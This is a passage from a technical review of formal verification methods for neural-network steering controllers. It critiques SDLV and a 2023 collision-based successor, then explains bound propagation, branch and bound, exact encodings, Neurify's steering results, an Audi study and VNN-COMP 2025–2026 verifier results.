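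Other methods have overtaken this family for proofs about image networks. Leading verifiers such as α,β-CROWN also search, but they divide the problem into parts and bound the output over each whole part, so they can't miss a violation that lies between checked points. Developers are still working on the order in which to search the parts, for example in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025).

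Some of these tools still use the saw-tooth method to solve problems with a single input. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) uses it to enclose the curve of an activation function between two straight lines. Adding tighter envelopes and local rates of change to the method increased the number of properties the tool could verify.

Bounds on the rate of change remain useful for networks with few inputs. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) trains networks to show that a controlled system settles into its target state. To verify them, it divides the possible states into boxes and bounds how fast both the output and its slope can change within each. Each box takes more computation to check, but the tighter bounds let the search discard many more boxes.

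## SDLV and its successor: applying the search to steering angles

*SDLV* (Wu, Lv and colleagues, 2021), short for "Steering with DLV", verifies steering angles using DLV's search with a new rule for deciding whether two images belong to the same class. (The lead author, Huihui Wu, is not the Wu who developed DeepGame.) The rule's limits vary from image to image, unlike the boundaries of fixed bins.

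Wu and colleagues present SDLV as the first tool, to their knowledge, that automatically verifies the safety of steering angles. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) had already defined steering-angle properties for DAVE-2 and DroNet, and the evaluation of the verifier Neurify had included similar properties even earlier.

### Three conditions for the same class

Let x be the original image, y a perturbed version, f(y) the network's steering angle for y, and "label" the human driver's angle for x. SDLV puts y in the same class as x if all three of these conditions hold:

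coverage(y) = coverage(x)

|f(y) − label| ≤ μ · RMSE₀

|f(y) − label| ≤ 0.04 · ξ

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that are active for a given image. The idea comes from DeepXplore, a 2017 testing tool. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* defines a neuron as active if its output is positive, while SDLV requires an output above 0.2. In a convolutional layer, each filter slides across the image and produces a grid of values called a feature map. SDLV treats each feature map as a single neuron and counts it as active if the map's average is above 0.2.

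RMSE₀ is the network's root mean square error on the original images, which measures how far its output typically is from the label. The user chooses the multiplier μ. Squaring both sides gives DeepTest's tolerance rule with λ = μ², so Wu and colleagues report their settings as values of μ².

The last condition uses the same −1 to 1 scale as the Udacity networks, where one degree is 1/25 = 0.04, so ξ is a limit in degrees.

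Suppose RMSE₀ is 2.5 degrees, μ² = 5 and ξ = 5. The RMSE limit is then √5 × 2.5 ≈ 5.6 degrees, and the degree limit is 5. If the driver steered 3 degrees, an output of 7.5 degrees deviates by 4.5 degrees, which meets both limits. An output of 8.3 degrees deviates by 5.3 degrees, which meets the RMSE limit but not the degree limit.

Both limits apply to the same quantity, the distance from the label. Together they are therefore a single tolerance,

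τ = min(μ · RMSE₀, 0.04 · ξ),

and the larger limit has no effect. In the example, τ is 5 degrees, and removing the RMSE limit would change nothing.

DeepTest (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) also has two criteria. It applies the error-based tolerance to each altered image. For simple alterations such as rotation or blur, it also compares the mean squared error over all the images altered in the same way with that over the original images, and discards the alteration if the two differ too much. SDLV has the degree limit instead of this filter, but the limit applies to one image at a time, so it only repeats the tolerance with a different number.

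Wu and colleagues justify the degree limit by stating that an accident becomes highly likely when the angle changes by more than 6 degrees, but they give no calculation. Ghalan and colleagues derived a limit of 0.84 degrees from a car's motion. This is about a seventh of 6 degrees, although it applies to a persistent error rather than one in a single frame.

The reference output is also ambiguous. The definition measures deviations from the human label, but Wu and colleagues assume in their experiments that the network's original output is the correct angle. If the network's error on the original image exceeds τ, the label-based condition is violated before the search changes the image.

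### The search on DAVE-2

Wu and colleagues trained a version of DAVE-2 with more than a million parameters on a public set of colour driving images, each 135 by 240 pixels. Training took over six hours. SDLV started at the first hidden layer, which has 1,824 values according to the paper, and changed selected values in steps of 1, as DLV did. For most images that had a counterexample, it needed to change fewer than 100 values, and for some fewer than 20. Finding a counterexample took 5 to 25 minutes on a desktop computer.

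For the main comparison, they chose 100 random images, set μ² and ξ to 5, and used DLV's single-path search. They ran DeepTest on the same images with λ = 5. Each distance is the average distance between an original image and the altered image that the tool returned.

| Tool | Values varied, at most | Images with a counterexample | L1 distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTest | no limit | 19% | 25,731 | 159.6 |
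| SDLV | 50 | 37% | 10,246 | 97.1 |
| SDLV | 150 | 52% | 16,531 | 112.6 |
| SDLV | 300 | 73% | 38,360 | 199.7 |

SDLV found more counterexamples than DeepTest at every setting, partly because its rule is stricter. A perturbed image can fail on the degree limit or on coverage, neither of which DeepTest checks. In a separate run that allows a fairer comparison, SDLV used only DeepTest's own rule, the RMSE limit, and varied at most 150 values. It still found counterexamples for 43% of the same images, more than twice DeepTest's rate.

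The tools also search different sets of images. DeepTest's alterations, such as rain or blur, imitate conditions a car could meet, while SDLV accepts any image that produces the changed values. SDLV's higher success rate shows that its search is good at producing large steering errors, but it doesn't show that a car would make those errors on the road.

Most of the changes were substantial. A 135 by 240 colour image has 97,200 values, which Wu and colleagues scale to lie between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over these values, the average L1 distance at 50 dimensions is a change of 0.105 per value, or about 27 of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image. At 300 dimensions the average change is 0.39, more than a third of the way from black to white. The definition assumes that the driver's angle remains correct for the altered image, which is hard to justify after changes of this size.

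The figures for 300 dimensions are also inconsistent with the stated scale. If no value can change by more than 1, squaring a change never makes it larger, so the square of the L2 distance can't exceed the L1 distance. The same limit applies to the averages, but the square of the average L2 distance (199.7² ≈ 39,900) is larger than the average L1 distance (38,360). Either the search moved some pixel values outside the valid range, or the distances use a different scale.

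Wu and colleagues treat the larger distances as an advantage, because a counterexample further from the original is more likely to mislead other networks trained on the same data. However, a counterexample closer to the original shows a more serious lack of robustness in this network.

In about 27 minutes, the multi-path search found a much closer image that changed the steering angle from 2.57 to 0.23 degrees, with an L1 distance of 420. That distance would be about one brightness step per value if spread evenly. Wu and colleagues considered this search too slow to use on all 100 images.

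### Looser tolerances and expert judgement

On another 100 random images, Wu and colleagues varied the tolerance while letting the search change at most 150 values:

| μ² | ξ | Images with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 63% |
| 4 | 5 | 57% |
| 6 | 6 | 42% |

The rates fall as the tolerance grows, as expected. The paper does not report RMSE₀, but the rates suggest a lower bound. Raising ξ from 4 to 5 with μ² unchanged lowered the rate, so at the tightest setting the degree limit was probably smaller than the RMSE-based limit. If so, 2 · RMSE₀ was above 4 degrees, and the network's typical error was above 2 degrees.

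A result counted as a counterexample only if three experts all agreed. The percentages therefore depend on the experts' judgement as well as on the formal definition, and the paper doesn't report how many results they rejected. If the specification were right, the experts' review would be unnecessary, because any output outside the tolerance would be a violation by definition.

Tian and colleagues also checked their results by hand and judged 130 of DeepTest's 6,339 reported errors, about 2%, to be false alarms. They described the check as subjective and approximate, and published the count separately instead of including it in the success rate.

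### What neuron coverage contributes

To show the effect of each condition, Wu and colleagues reran the search on the 100 images from the DeepTest comparison, with at most 150 values varied and both parameters at 5:

| Conditions applied | Images with a counterexample |
|---|---|
| Coverage only | 29% |
| RMSE limit only | 43% |
| Degree limit only | 47% |
| Both limits | 51% |
| Both limits and coverage | 52% |

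The 51% is puzzling. Any output that exceeds the larger limit also exceeds the smaller one, so applying both should give the same result as applying the smaller one alone. The degree limit appears to be the smaller, since the search found more counterexamples with it, so the combined rate should be 47%. Wu and colleagues don't explain the extra four images, which might come from random variation in the search or the experts' decisions.

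Adding coverage raised the rate from 51% to 52%, a difference of one image. Since four images are already unexplained, this is very little evidence that coverage contributes anything.

Wu and colleagues take the extra image as a sign that coverage plays some role. They also argue that coverage compensates when the limits are too loose, and point out that SDLV still found counterexamples for 42% of images with both parameters at 6. But they report no run at that setting without coverage, so the limits alone might account for the 42%.

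Their main argument is statistical. On 3,000 test images, coverage and steering angle had a Spearman correlation of −0.25. This measure compares the images' ranking by coverage with their ranking by steering angle, and runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order), with 0 meaning no consistent relationship. Coverage also differed between left and right turns, by an amount Wu and colleagues classify as large. They conclude that equal coverage is a reasonable requirement for equal steering angles.

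The correlation is statistically significant, but with 3,000 images even a weak one would be. Squaring −0.25 gives about 0.06, so the ranking by coverage accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in the ranking by angle. The correlation also differs between networks. Tian and colleagues found 0.78 for Epoch, −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo, another entry in the Udacity competition.

Even a strong correlation would not justify the condition, because these figures describe how coverage varies between different road scenes, while SDLV compares one scene with an altered copy of itself. SDLV also requires coverage to be exactly equal, which a correlation doesn't support in either direction.

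Suppose a network has 200 neurons and 80 are active, so coverage is 40%. A perturbation raises one neuron's output from 0.199 to 0.201 and changes the steering by 0.01 degrees. Coverage rises to 40.5%, and SDLV reports a change of class. Another perturbation switches off ten neurons and switches on ten others. Coverage remains 40%, so the condition holds even though the network now processes the image quite differently.

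Requiring equal coverage can only make SDLV's classes narrower. If every image in a region has the same SDLV class, the steering angle stays within the tolerance throughout the region. But a change of class doesn't show that the angle left the tolerance, because coverage alone may have changed. SDLV's translation is therefore not an exact reduction, whereas the layers added by Shriver and colleagues do give one.

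The multi-path counterexample may be a case of this. The angle changed by 2.34 degrees, well within a 5-degree limit if the original output was correct, as Wu and colleagues assume. The image could still have failed on coverage, or the run may have used tighter limits. The paper does not give the limits for this example.

Other researchers have questioned neuron coverage in its original role as a measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a network. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, found that improving coverage does not help improve robustness. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), methods that try to raise coverage find fewer defects than gradient-based methods. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) reports an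 experiment where taking coverage into account led to fewer useful test inputs. None of these papers examines SDLV's use of coverage to define a class, but they give no reason to expect coverage to work better for that purpose.

### When the search finds nothing

Wu and colleagues call a network verified for an image if SDLV finds no counterexample in any layer. As with DLV, the absence of a counterexample is a proof only if the search covers the whole region and no violation can lie between neighbouring points. They establish neither condition for DAVE-2.

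SDLV's results show that its verdict is unreliable when it finds no counterexample. Varying at most 50 values, it found none for 63 of the 100 images. Varying up to 300, it found counterexamples for 73 images, so at least 36 of those 63 did have one. Some of the remaining 27 images might also have counterexamples that SDLV could find by varying more values.

The step size also leaves gaps. Wu and colleagues describe the selected values as lying between −1 and 1, so a step of 1 covers half of that range. A steering network's output changes continuously as a value moves from 0 to 1, and it could leave the tolerance and return, as the two-unit network's output did between fog strengths of 0.9 and 1. SDLV would miss this because it does not evaluate any point between 0 and 1.

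Wu and colleagues also suggest that checking several images that activate different neurons can verify the robustness of the whole network. However, each proof covers only the region around one image, no matter how many neurons the images activate.

The paper understates how much of the first layer its counterexamples change. It reports 27 of 1,824 values as 0.0148% and 111 as 0.06% because it labels fractions as percentages. The correct figures are 1.5% and 6.1%.

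The total of 1,824 is doubtful, because DLV's first layer had 21,632 values for MNIST digits, which are much smaller than colour road images. In NVIDIA's design, the first convolutional layer has 24 filters, each with 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights and one bias, which makes 24 × 76 = 1,824 parameters, exactly the number in the paper. Moving 24 such filters across a 135 by 240 image two pixels at a time produces 24 × 66 × 118 = 186,912 output values. Wu and colleagues may have counted parameters instead of values, in which case a search over 300 values covers 0.16% of the layer, not 16%.

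### A limit based on avoiding collisions

In their 2023 paper *Verification of Steering Angle Safety for Self-Driving Cars Using Convex Optimization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues replaced all three conditions. Several of them had worked on SDLV, and they called its rule too coarse for avoiding collisions because it relied only on statistics. The new method keeps DLV's search but uses the positions of other vehicles to calculate which steering angles are safe.

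The calculation comes from fail-safe trajectory planning, which gives a car a collision-free path to follow if other road users behave unexpectedly. Wu and colleagues use a shortened version:

1. A prediction tool calculates every area that each nearby vehicle could occupy over the next moments.
2. These areas limit how far forward the car may travel. In a lane change, they also limit how far back it may be.
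3. Three equal circles stand in for the shape of the car. For each circle, the method calculates how far it can move sideways without touching an occupied area.
4. A solver finds the best path within these limits, first along the lane and then across it.
5. The path across the lane gives the steering angle, which Wu and colleagues call the critical angle for avoiding a collision.

The sideways motion follows two simple equations. If d is the car's distance from a reference path, θ its heading, θ_Γ the heading of the path, v the speed and κ the curvature of the car's route, then

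rate of change of d = v · (θ − θ_Γ)

rate of change of θ = v · κ.

The curvature κ is 1/r, the quantity that NVIDIA's original DAVE-2 outputs. The method plans the motion along the lane first because the equations are linear once the speed is fixed. The sideways problem is then convex, meaning that any solution better than all nearby solutions is the best overall, so a solver can find it quickly.

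The solver chooses the path with the lowest total cost over the planning period, where the cost at each moment is

0.2 · d² + 2 · (θ − θ_Γ)² + 20 · κ² + 20 · (rate of change of κ)².

This cost favours a smooth path close to the reference, which is sensible for driving but does not obviously give a critical angle. The largest safe angle would come from steering as sharply as the limits allow, whereas this cost penalises sharp steering. If the road is clear, the limits have no effect and the solver returns a comfortable angle for following the lane. Wu and colleagues use the loosest sideways limits, but this doesn't change the cost that the solver minimises.

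The critical angle also depends on traffic that the driving images do not show. For two of their examples, Wu and colleagues assumed a two-lane motorway with a faster vehicle in the left lane and a slower one ahead of the car. They gave the car a speed of 33 metres per second, although their table of experimental parameters limits it to 15. Different assumptions about the traffic could change the critical angle, and so the verdict on the same image and network.

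### An interval with the network's own prediction at one end

Let p be the network's prediction for the original image and c the critical angle. The new rule puts a perturbed image in the same class if its angle lies between the two:

min(p, c) ≤ f(y) ≤ max(p, c).

The original prediction p is therefore always an endpoint of the safe interval. The output may move towards the critical angle c by as much as |c − p|, but any change away from c, however small, is a violation.

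Suppose positive angles are to the left, the network predicts 1 degree, and steering more than 5 degrees to the left would hit another car. The safe interval is then 1 to 5 degrees. A perturbed output of 4.9 degrees passes even though it is only 0.1 degrees from a collision, while an output of 0.9 degrees fails even though it steers further away from the other car.

The rule can also accept dangerous angles when the original prediction is wrong. If the network predicts 10 degrees in the same situation, the interval runs from 5 to 10, and nearly every angle in it causes a collision. A perturbation that lowers the angle to 3 degrees, however, counts as a violation. Wu and colleagues avoid this case by assuming the original prediction is correct.

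Practically every image must have a counterexample under this rule, because a ReLU network is linear close to almost any image. If a slight change to one pixel raises the steering angle there, the opposite change lowers it, and one of the two moves the angle away from c. The only exceptions are images where no slight change affects the steering, which a useful steering network will rarely produce, and images where a pixel can't change in the required direction because it is already black or white.

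The results fit this prediction. Using the single-path search on 100 images, Wu and colleagues found counterexamples for nearly all of them:

| Values varied, at most | SDLV | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37% | 91% |
| 150 | 52% | 94% |
| 300 | 73% | 98% |

The SDLV column repeats the 2021 figures exactly. The 2023 paper describes choosing 100 images at random but does not state whether they are the same images as in 2021, so the two columns may come from different samples.

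The individual examples show what the new rule counts as a violation. This table lists six of the eleven that the paper illustrates:

| Original angle | Perturbed angle | Change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| −13.12° | −13.06° | 0.06° | violation |
| −4.47° | −4.58° | 0.11° | violation |
| −11.89° | −12.14° | 0.25° | violation |
| 2.57° | 1.21° | 1.36° | violation |
| −16.43° | −14.29° | 2.14° | no violation found |
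| −17.38° | −14.32° | 3.06° | no violation found |

The paper shows nine violations, with steering angle changes of between 0.06 and 1.36 degrees. The two images it reports as safe have larger changes than any of the nine, which is possible because the verdict depends mainly on the direction of the change. The paper does not give the critical angle for any of the eleven images, so readers can't check how far each output was from a collision.

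A change of 0.06 degrees has little effect on a car. Ghalan and colleagues calculated that at 20 miles an hour, a steering error of 0.84 degrees uses up the 67 centimetres of spare room on one side of the lane. The sideways drift is proportional to the error, so an error of 0.06 degrees lasting equally long would move the car about 5 centimetres, or about 12 centimetres at 13.9 metres per second, the target speed in the 2023 experiments.

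Wu and colleagues instead conclude that the new interval is stricter and more precise than SDLV's rule. They cite the higher success rates and two images where SDLV found no violation after varying up to 300 values, while the new method found one as soon as it changed the first value. But the steering angles for these images changed by 0.06 and 0.11 degrees, which SDLV's limits are meant to allow, so the two images are not evidence that SDLV missed a danger.

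The new rule is stricter for changes away from the critical angle. A high success rate does not show that it is more precise, because a rule that rejected every change would reach 100%. In some cases the search found a counterexample within seconds, compared with at least 5 minutes for SDLV. This speed is also to be expected from a rule that rejects about half of all possible directions of change.

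The 2023 paper repeats the error in the percentages. One counterexample changes one of the layer's 1,824 values, which is 0.055% of the layer, but the paper reports it as 0.00055%.

Collision-based limits are still a better starting point than SDLV's statistical conditions, and a different interval would avoid the main problem. An engineer could calculate two critical angles, the furthest the car can safely steer to the left and to the right, and check that the original prediction lies between them. The permitted band would then leave room on both sides of the prediction, unless the prediction is at a limit. A current verifier could check such a band directly, without classes or DLV's search.

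## Bounding the output directly, without classes

A verifier can check a steering tolerance without using classes. It calculates an interval [l, u] that is certain to contain every output over the input region. With reference output r and tolerance τ, the property holds if

r − τ ≤ l and u ≤ r + τ.

The interval always contains the true range of outputs, but it may be wider. Researchers call the calculation bound propagation because it passes the whole input region through the network layer by layer. The main difficulty is keeping the interval narrow enough to be useful.

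### Interval arithmetic on the two-unit network

The two-unit network from the first section is small enough to work through by hand. Its input x is the strength of the fog, and its output is the change in steering in degrees:

h₁ = ReLU(x − 0.9)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.95)

output = 100·h₁ − 200·h₂

Take thick fog, with x between 0.9 and 1, where the true range is 0 to 5 degrees.

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range. Here x − 0.9 lies between 0 and 0.1, and so does h₁. Similarly, x − 0.95 lies between −0.05 and 0.05, and the ReLU sets negative values to 0, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.05. Therefore 100·h₁ lies between 0 and 10, and −200·h₂ lies between −10 and 0. Adding the two ranges gives −10 to 10 degrees, which is four times as wide as the true range.

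The upper bound of 10 combines h₁ = 0.1, which requires a fog strength of x = 1, with h₂ = 0, which requires x to be at most 0.95, so no single fog strength can produce both. Interval arithmetic bounds each value separately, without accounting for the fact that both depend on the same x. In a deep network, this loss of precision grows with every layer.

### Linear envelopes

Linear bound propagation preserves some of that dependence by enclosing each unit between two straight lines. CROWN, a 2018 method on which the winner of the 2026 competition builds, works this way. If a unit's input z is never negative over the region, the ReLU passes it through and no approximation is necessary. If z is never positive, the unit is always zero. Only a unit whose input can have either sign needs an envelope. If z ranges from l to u, with l < 0 < u, then

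αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range, and the lower line passes through the origin.

In thick fog h₁ equals x − 0.9 exactly. For h₂, z is x − 0.95, l is −0.05 and u is 0.05, so the upper line is 0.5(x − 0.9). With α = 0.5, the lower line is 0.5(x − 0.95). Because h₂ has a negative weight, its lower line gives the upper bound on the output, and its upper line gives the lower bound:

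output ≤ 100(x − 0.9) − 200 · 0.5(x − 0.95) = 5

output ≥ 100(x − 0.9) − 200 · 0.5(x − 0.9) = 0

The x terms cancel, and the result is the exact range. If the reference is 0 and the tolerance is 6 degrees, the linear bounds prove the property, but interval arithmetic does not.

The upper bound depends on the slope α of the lower line. With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound in this example would be 10 again. A later version of the method, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bounds. The 2018 verifier Neurify always uses the slope u/(u − l), which is 0.5 in this case.

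In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes these lines layer by layer until it has bounded the output by a weighted sum of pixel values. The maximum of that sum over an L∞ region is easy to find, because each pixel can be set to whichever end of its range makes the sum larger.

Linear bounds are rarely exact in a trained network, but they are usually much tighter than interval bounds. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), which introduced Neurify, compared the two methods on three networks that classify digits. Neurify's output ranges were on average a little less than half as wide as those from interval arithmetic. Liu and colleagues point out that Neurify's bounds for a unit do not always lie inside the interval bounds. At x = 0.9, for example, the lower line for h₂ is at −0.025, although a ReLU can't output a negative number. A verifier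 can calculate both and keep the tighter bound at each end.

### Branch and bound

Linear envelopes give much looser bounds over the full range of fog, from 0 to 1, because each unit can now be on or off. Even with the best slopes, the bounds are −9 and 9.5 degrees, compared with −10 and 10 from interval arithmetic.

Branch and bound solves this by dividing the problem into cases. Suppose the verifier splits on h₁:

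- If x is at most 0.9, both units are off and the output is 0.
- If x is at least 0.9, the calculation for thick fog applies and the output is between 0 and 5.

The two cases cover every fog strength, so one split is enough to prove that the steering changes by at most 6 degrees.

If the tolerance is 2 degrees, the upper bound of 5 is too high, so the verifier also splits on h₂. For x between 0.9 and 0.95, the network's output is exactly 100(x − 0.9), which reaches 5 degrees at x = 0.95. Running the network at that point confirms the violation. Once the verifier has fixed the state of every ReLU unit, the network is linear and a linear solver can find its exact range. Branch and bound therefore always reaches an answer for a ReLU network, though it may need a great many cases.

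A verifier can also split the input, for example by halving the range of fog. This works well for a few inputs, but halving the range of each of the 39,600 values in a DAVE-2 image would create 2^39,600 parts. Neurify instead splits on units, starting with those that most influence the output. In each resulting case, a linear solver looks for a violation within the envelopes. If it finds a candidate, Neurify runs the real network on it, and if the candidate is not a violation, Neurify splits on another unit. In one test on a convolutional digit classifier, linear bounds alone left 58 of 100 images undecided, and splitting reduced this to 12.

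### Exact encodings

An engineer can also describe the network exactly and pass it to a general-purpose solver. In mixed-integer programming, the description consists of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU unit h with input z between l and u, a variable a that is either 0 or 1 records whether the unit is on:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These inequalities force h to equal z when a = 1 and to equal 0 when a = 0. The solver can then look for the largest and smallest outputs directly, which gives the exact output margin. For the fog network, it would return 5 degrees at x = 0.95.

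If a could also take values between 0 and 1, the inequalities would allow every point between the ReLU and the upper line of its linear envelope. Solvers usually start from this relaxed version and then branch on a, so tighter values of l and u make the problem easier to solve. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks and takes l and u from its own linear bounds.

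SMT solvers such as Reluplex require each unit to satisfy a logical condition that either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. They look for values that satisfy all these conditions, lie in the input region and violate the property. If no such values exist, the property holds. NeuralSAT, another competition tool, combines this approach with bound propagation. When it finds an impossible combination of unit states, it records that combination and skips other cases that contain it.

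Exact encodings can be slow. For one property of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, Reluplex took more than five days in total, while Neurify took less than eight minutes.

Interval arithmetic and linear envelopes are sound but incomplete. Branch and bound and the exact encodings are also sound, and they are complete for ReLU networks. These are properties of the mathematical methods, and a program that implements them can still have bugs. Wang and colleagues report that a rounding bug made Reluplex return false counterexamples for two safe ACAS Xu networks. Neurify rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up to avoid such errors.

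### "Not proved" does not mean "violated"

If the interval extends beyond the tolerance band, either the network violates the property or the bounds are too loose. In thick fog, interval arithmetic gives −10 to 10 degrees, so it cannot prove either the 6-degree tolerance, which holds, or the 2-degree tolerance, which does not. To prove a violation, the verifier must find an input that causes one, unless the whole interval lies outside the band.

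In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) trained a network to locate the centre of a LEGO road in images of 112 by 112 pixels. For one image, they let every normalised pixel value change by up to 0.001, and the verifier NNV bounded the predicted horizontal position between 9 and 107. With changes of up to 0.01, the interval covered the entire image. They take this as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes. But NNV was estimating the bounds, so the intervals could equally be wide because of the method, and the paper reports no pair of images that shows such a large change in output.

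In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues compared three fast, approximate verification settings with a complete one on the same properties. They trained three small networks to imitate an adaptive cruise control, which computes an acceleration from the car's speed and the relative speed and distance of the vehicle ahead. All settings proved that the acceleration stays between −3 and 1 metres per second squared. Another property required the car not to accelerate when the vehicle ahead was too close, with 20 metres of slack in the definition of "too close". For the deepest network, the three approximate settings returned "false", but the complete one proved the property. For the other two networks, the complete setting also returned "false", so those violations are real.

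However, the violations may be harmless. The paper defines the safe distance using the car's own speed, but the verified condition, as printed, uses the relative speed. Under that condition, a vehicle 60 metres ahead and pulling away at 50 metres per second counts as too close, even though accelerating would be reasonable.

### A lower bound on the margin

The interval also shows how much room is left within the tolerance. No output can be further from r than the more distant end of the interval, so

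output margin ≥ τ − max(u − r, r − l).

In thick fog with r = 0 and τ = 6, the linear bounds guarantee a margin of at least 1 degree. Interval arithmetic guarantees only −4 degrees, so it can't show whether the property holds.

With a class test, the engineer has to search for the margin by bisection, whereas a single output interval gives the margin for every tolerance. If the engineer later tightens the limit from 6 to 5.5 degrees, the guaranteed margin falls from 1 to 0.5 degrees, and there is no need to recompute the interval.

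### Neurify's steering results

Neurify applied these methods to a steering network in 2018, three years before SDLV appeared. The network was a reduced version of DAVE-2, trained on Udacity's driving data, with 10,276 ReLU units and two convolutional layers instead of five. It took a 100 by 100 colour image and output a single steering angle. The property required the angle to stay within 30 degrees of the original.

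Wang and colleagues used four types of region: L∞ and L1 regions, where each pixel can change independently, and regions where the brightness or the contrast of the whole image changes. With a limit of one hour per property, Neurify proved 80 properties, found violations of 82 and left 58 undecided. The table gives some of the results for ten random images. The sizes of the L∞ and brightness changes appear to be in brightness levels out of 255.

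| Permitted change | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, up to 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| L∞, up to 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| L∞, up to 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Brightness, up to 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness, up to 100 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Contrast, down to 99% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast, down to 50% | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Neurify proved all ten images safe for brightness changes of up to 10 levels, but only half of them when each pixel value could change independently by up to one level. A brightness change is described by one number, while the L∞ region containing these independent changes has 30,000 variables.

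The tolerance of 30 degrees is generous. If it refers to the road wheels, it exceeds the Udacity scale's maximum of 25 degrees in either direction. If it refers to the steering wheel, it corresponds to roughly 2 degrees at the road wheels, more than twice Ghalan and colleagues' limit of 0.84 degrees. With a tighter tolerance, some of the proven cases would have been violations or undecided.

The number of proofs may also depend on the computer or the settings. On the 50 L∞ properties, the original evaluation had 29 violations and six proofs, while Shriver and colleagues' later run had 33 violations and no proofs.

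### Verifying only the last layers: the Audi study

Networks used in cars can have millions of neurons, far more than Neurify's steering network. Cheng and colleagues therefore verified only the layers closest to the output of their Audi network.

A proof that leaves out the early layers is still sound. Every image produces some combination of values where the verified part begins, so if no combination leads to a forbidden output, no image does. But most combinations never occur on a road, and some will lead to forbidden outputs. Calculating bounds from the full range of pixel values doesn't solve this, because it always led to counterexamples that experts rejected as unrealistic, such as images without texture.

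Cheng and colleagues therefore used the ranges of neuron values they observed in the training data, which came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway in varying weather and lanes. Separate limits for each neuron were often too loose, so the researchers sometimes also limited the difference between neighbouring neurons. They then encoded the last layers exactly, as a mixed-integer program.

This produced the proof described earlier, that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. The proof relies on a monitor for the late-layer values and a small classifier that recognises such bends. Cheng and colleagues also account for classifier errors. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the classifier misses it, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ, provided the examples used to train the classifier are themselves safe.

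Some properties could not be verified because the late layers no longer contained the necessary information. A classifier that tried to detect vehicles in neighbouring lanes from those layers did little better than chance. The study gives no input radius because its limits apply to late-layer values, not pixels. It also does not report how often the monitor would raise a warning, which determines how much of a drive the proof covers.

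### What competition tools can do now

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, shows how far direct bounding has progressed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, and again in 2026, ahead of Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

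Several benchmarks ask about numerical outputs. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six of them in 2025:

| Benchmark | What the network estimates or controls | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins RUL | remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| LinearizeNN | steering of a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
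| cGAN | distance to the vehicle ahead | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| NN4Sys | database and video-streaming quantities | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| ml4acopf | settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 58 | 5 | 6 |
| TLLVerifyBench | one number, from artificial networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN solved 432 of these 438 problems, and on Collins RUL and LinearizeNN five other tools also solved everything. A numerical output is clearly no obstacle in itself.

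These networks have far fewer inputs than a steering network that takes in camera images, though. The aircraft controller's input image comes from a generative network that takes four numbers, so the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. On image classifiers with 3,072 and 9,408 pixel values, α,β-CROWN solved 129 and 175 of 200 problems. It also solved all 18 problems for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values, but some of those problems changed only a single pixel. None of the benchmarks that the two reports describe tests a network that computes a car's steering angle from a raw road image. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues list a new set of 50 adaptive cruise control problems among the competition's less widely supported benchmarks.

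The 2025 results also show that a "proved" verdict can be wrong. One benchmark contained 50 problems with hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proved and CORA reported 18. On the classifier with 3,072 inputs, NNV reported 190 of 200 properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN returned counterexamples for 29. At least 19 of NNV's verdicts therefore conflict with a counterexample. This may be because NNV includes a method that offers only probabilistic guarantees. An engineer who relies on a proof should check it with a second tool and an adversarial attack.

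A tool that succeeds in the competition isn't necessarily easy to use. Bukhari and colleagues found α,β-CROWN unsuitable for their regression network without modification, even though it handles numerical limits in the competition. Of the four other verifiers they managed to install through DNNV, one returned "unknown" and three failed with errors. The researchers attribute part of the difficulty to their network's max-pooling and tanh layers, which many tools don't support.

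### When classes are still useful

Classes are still the natural choice when the vehicle acts on them. ACAS Xu, for example, selects one of five advisories, so the property to verify is whether that selection changes.

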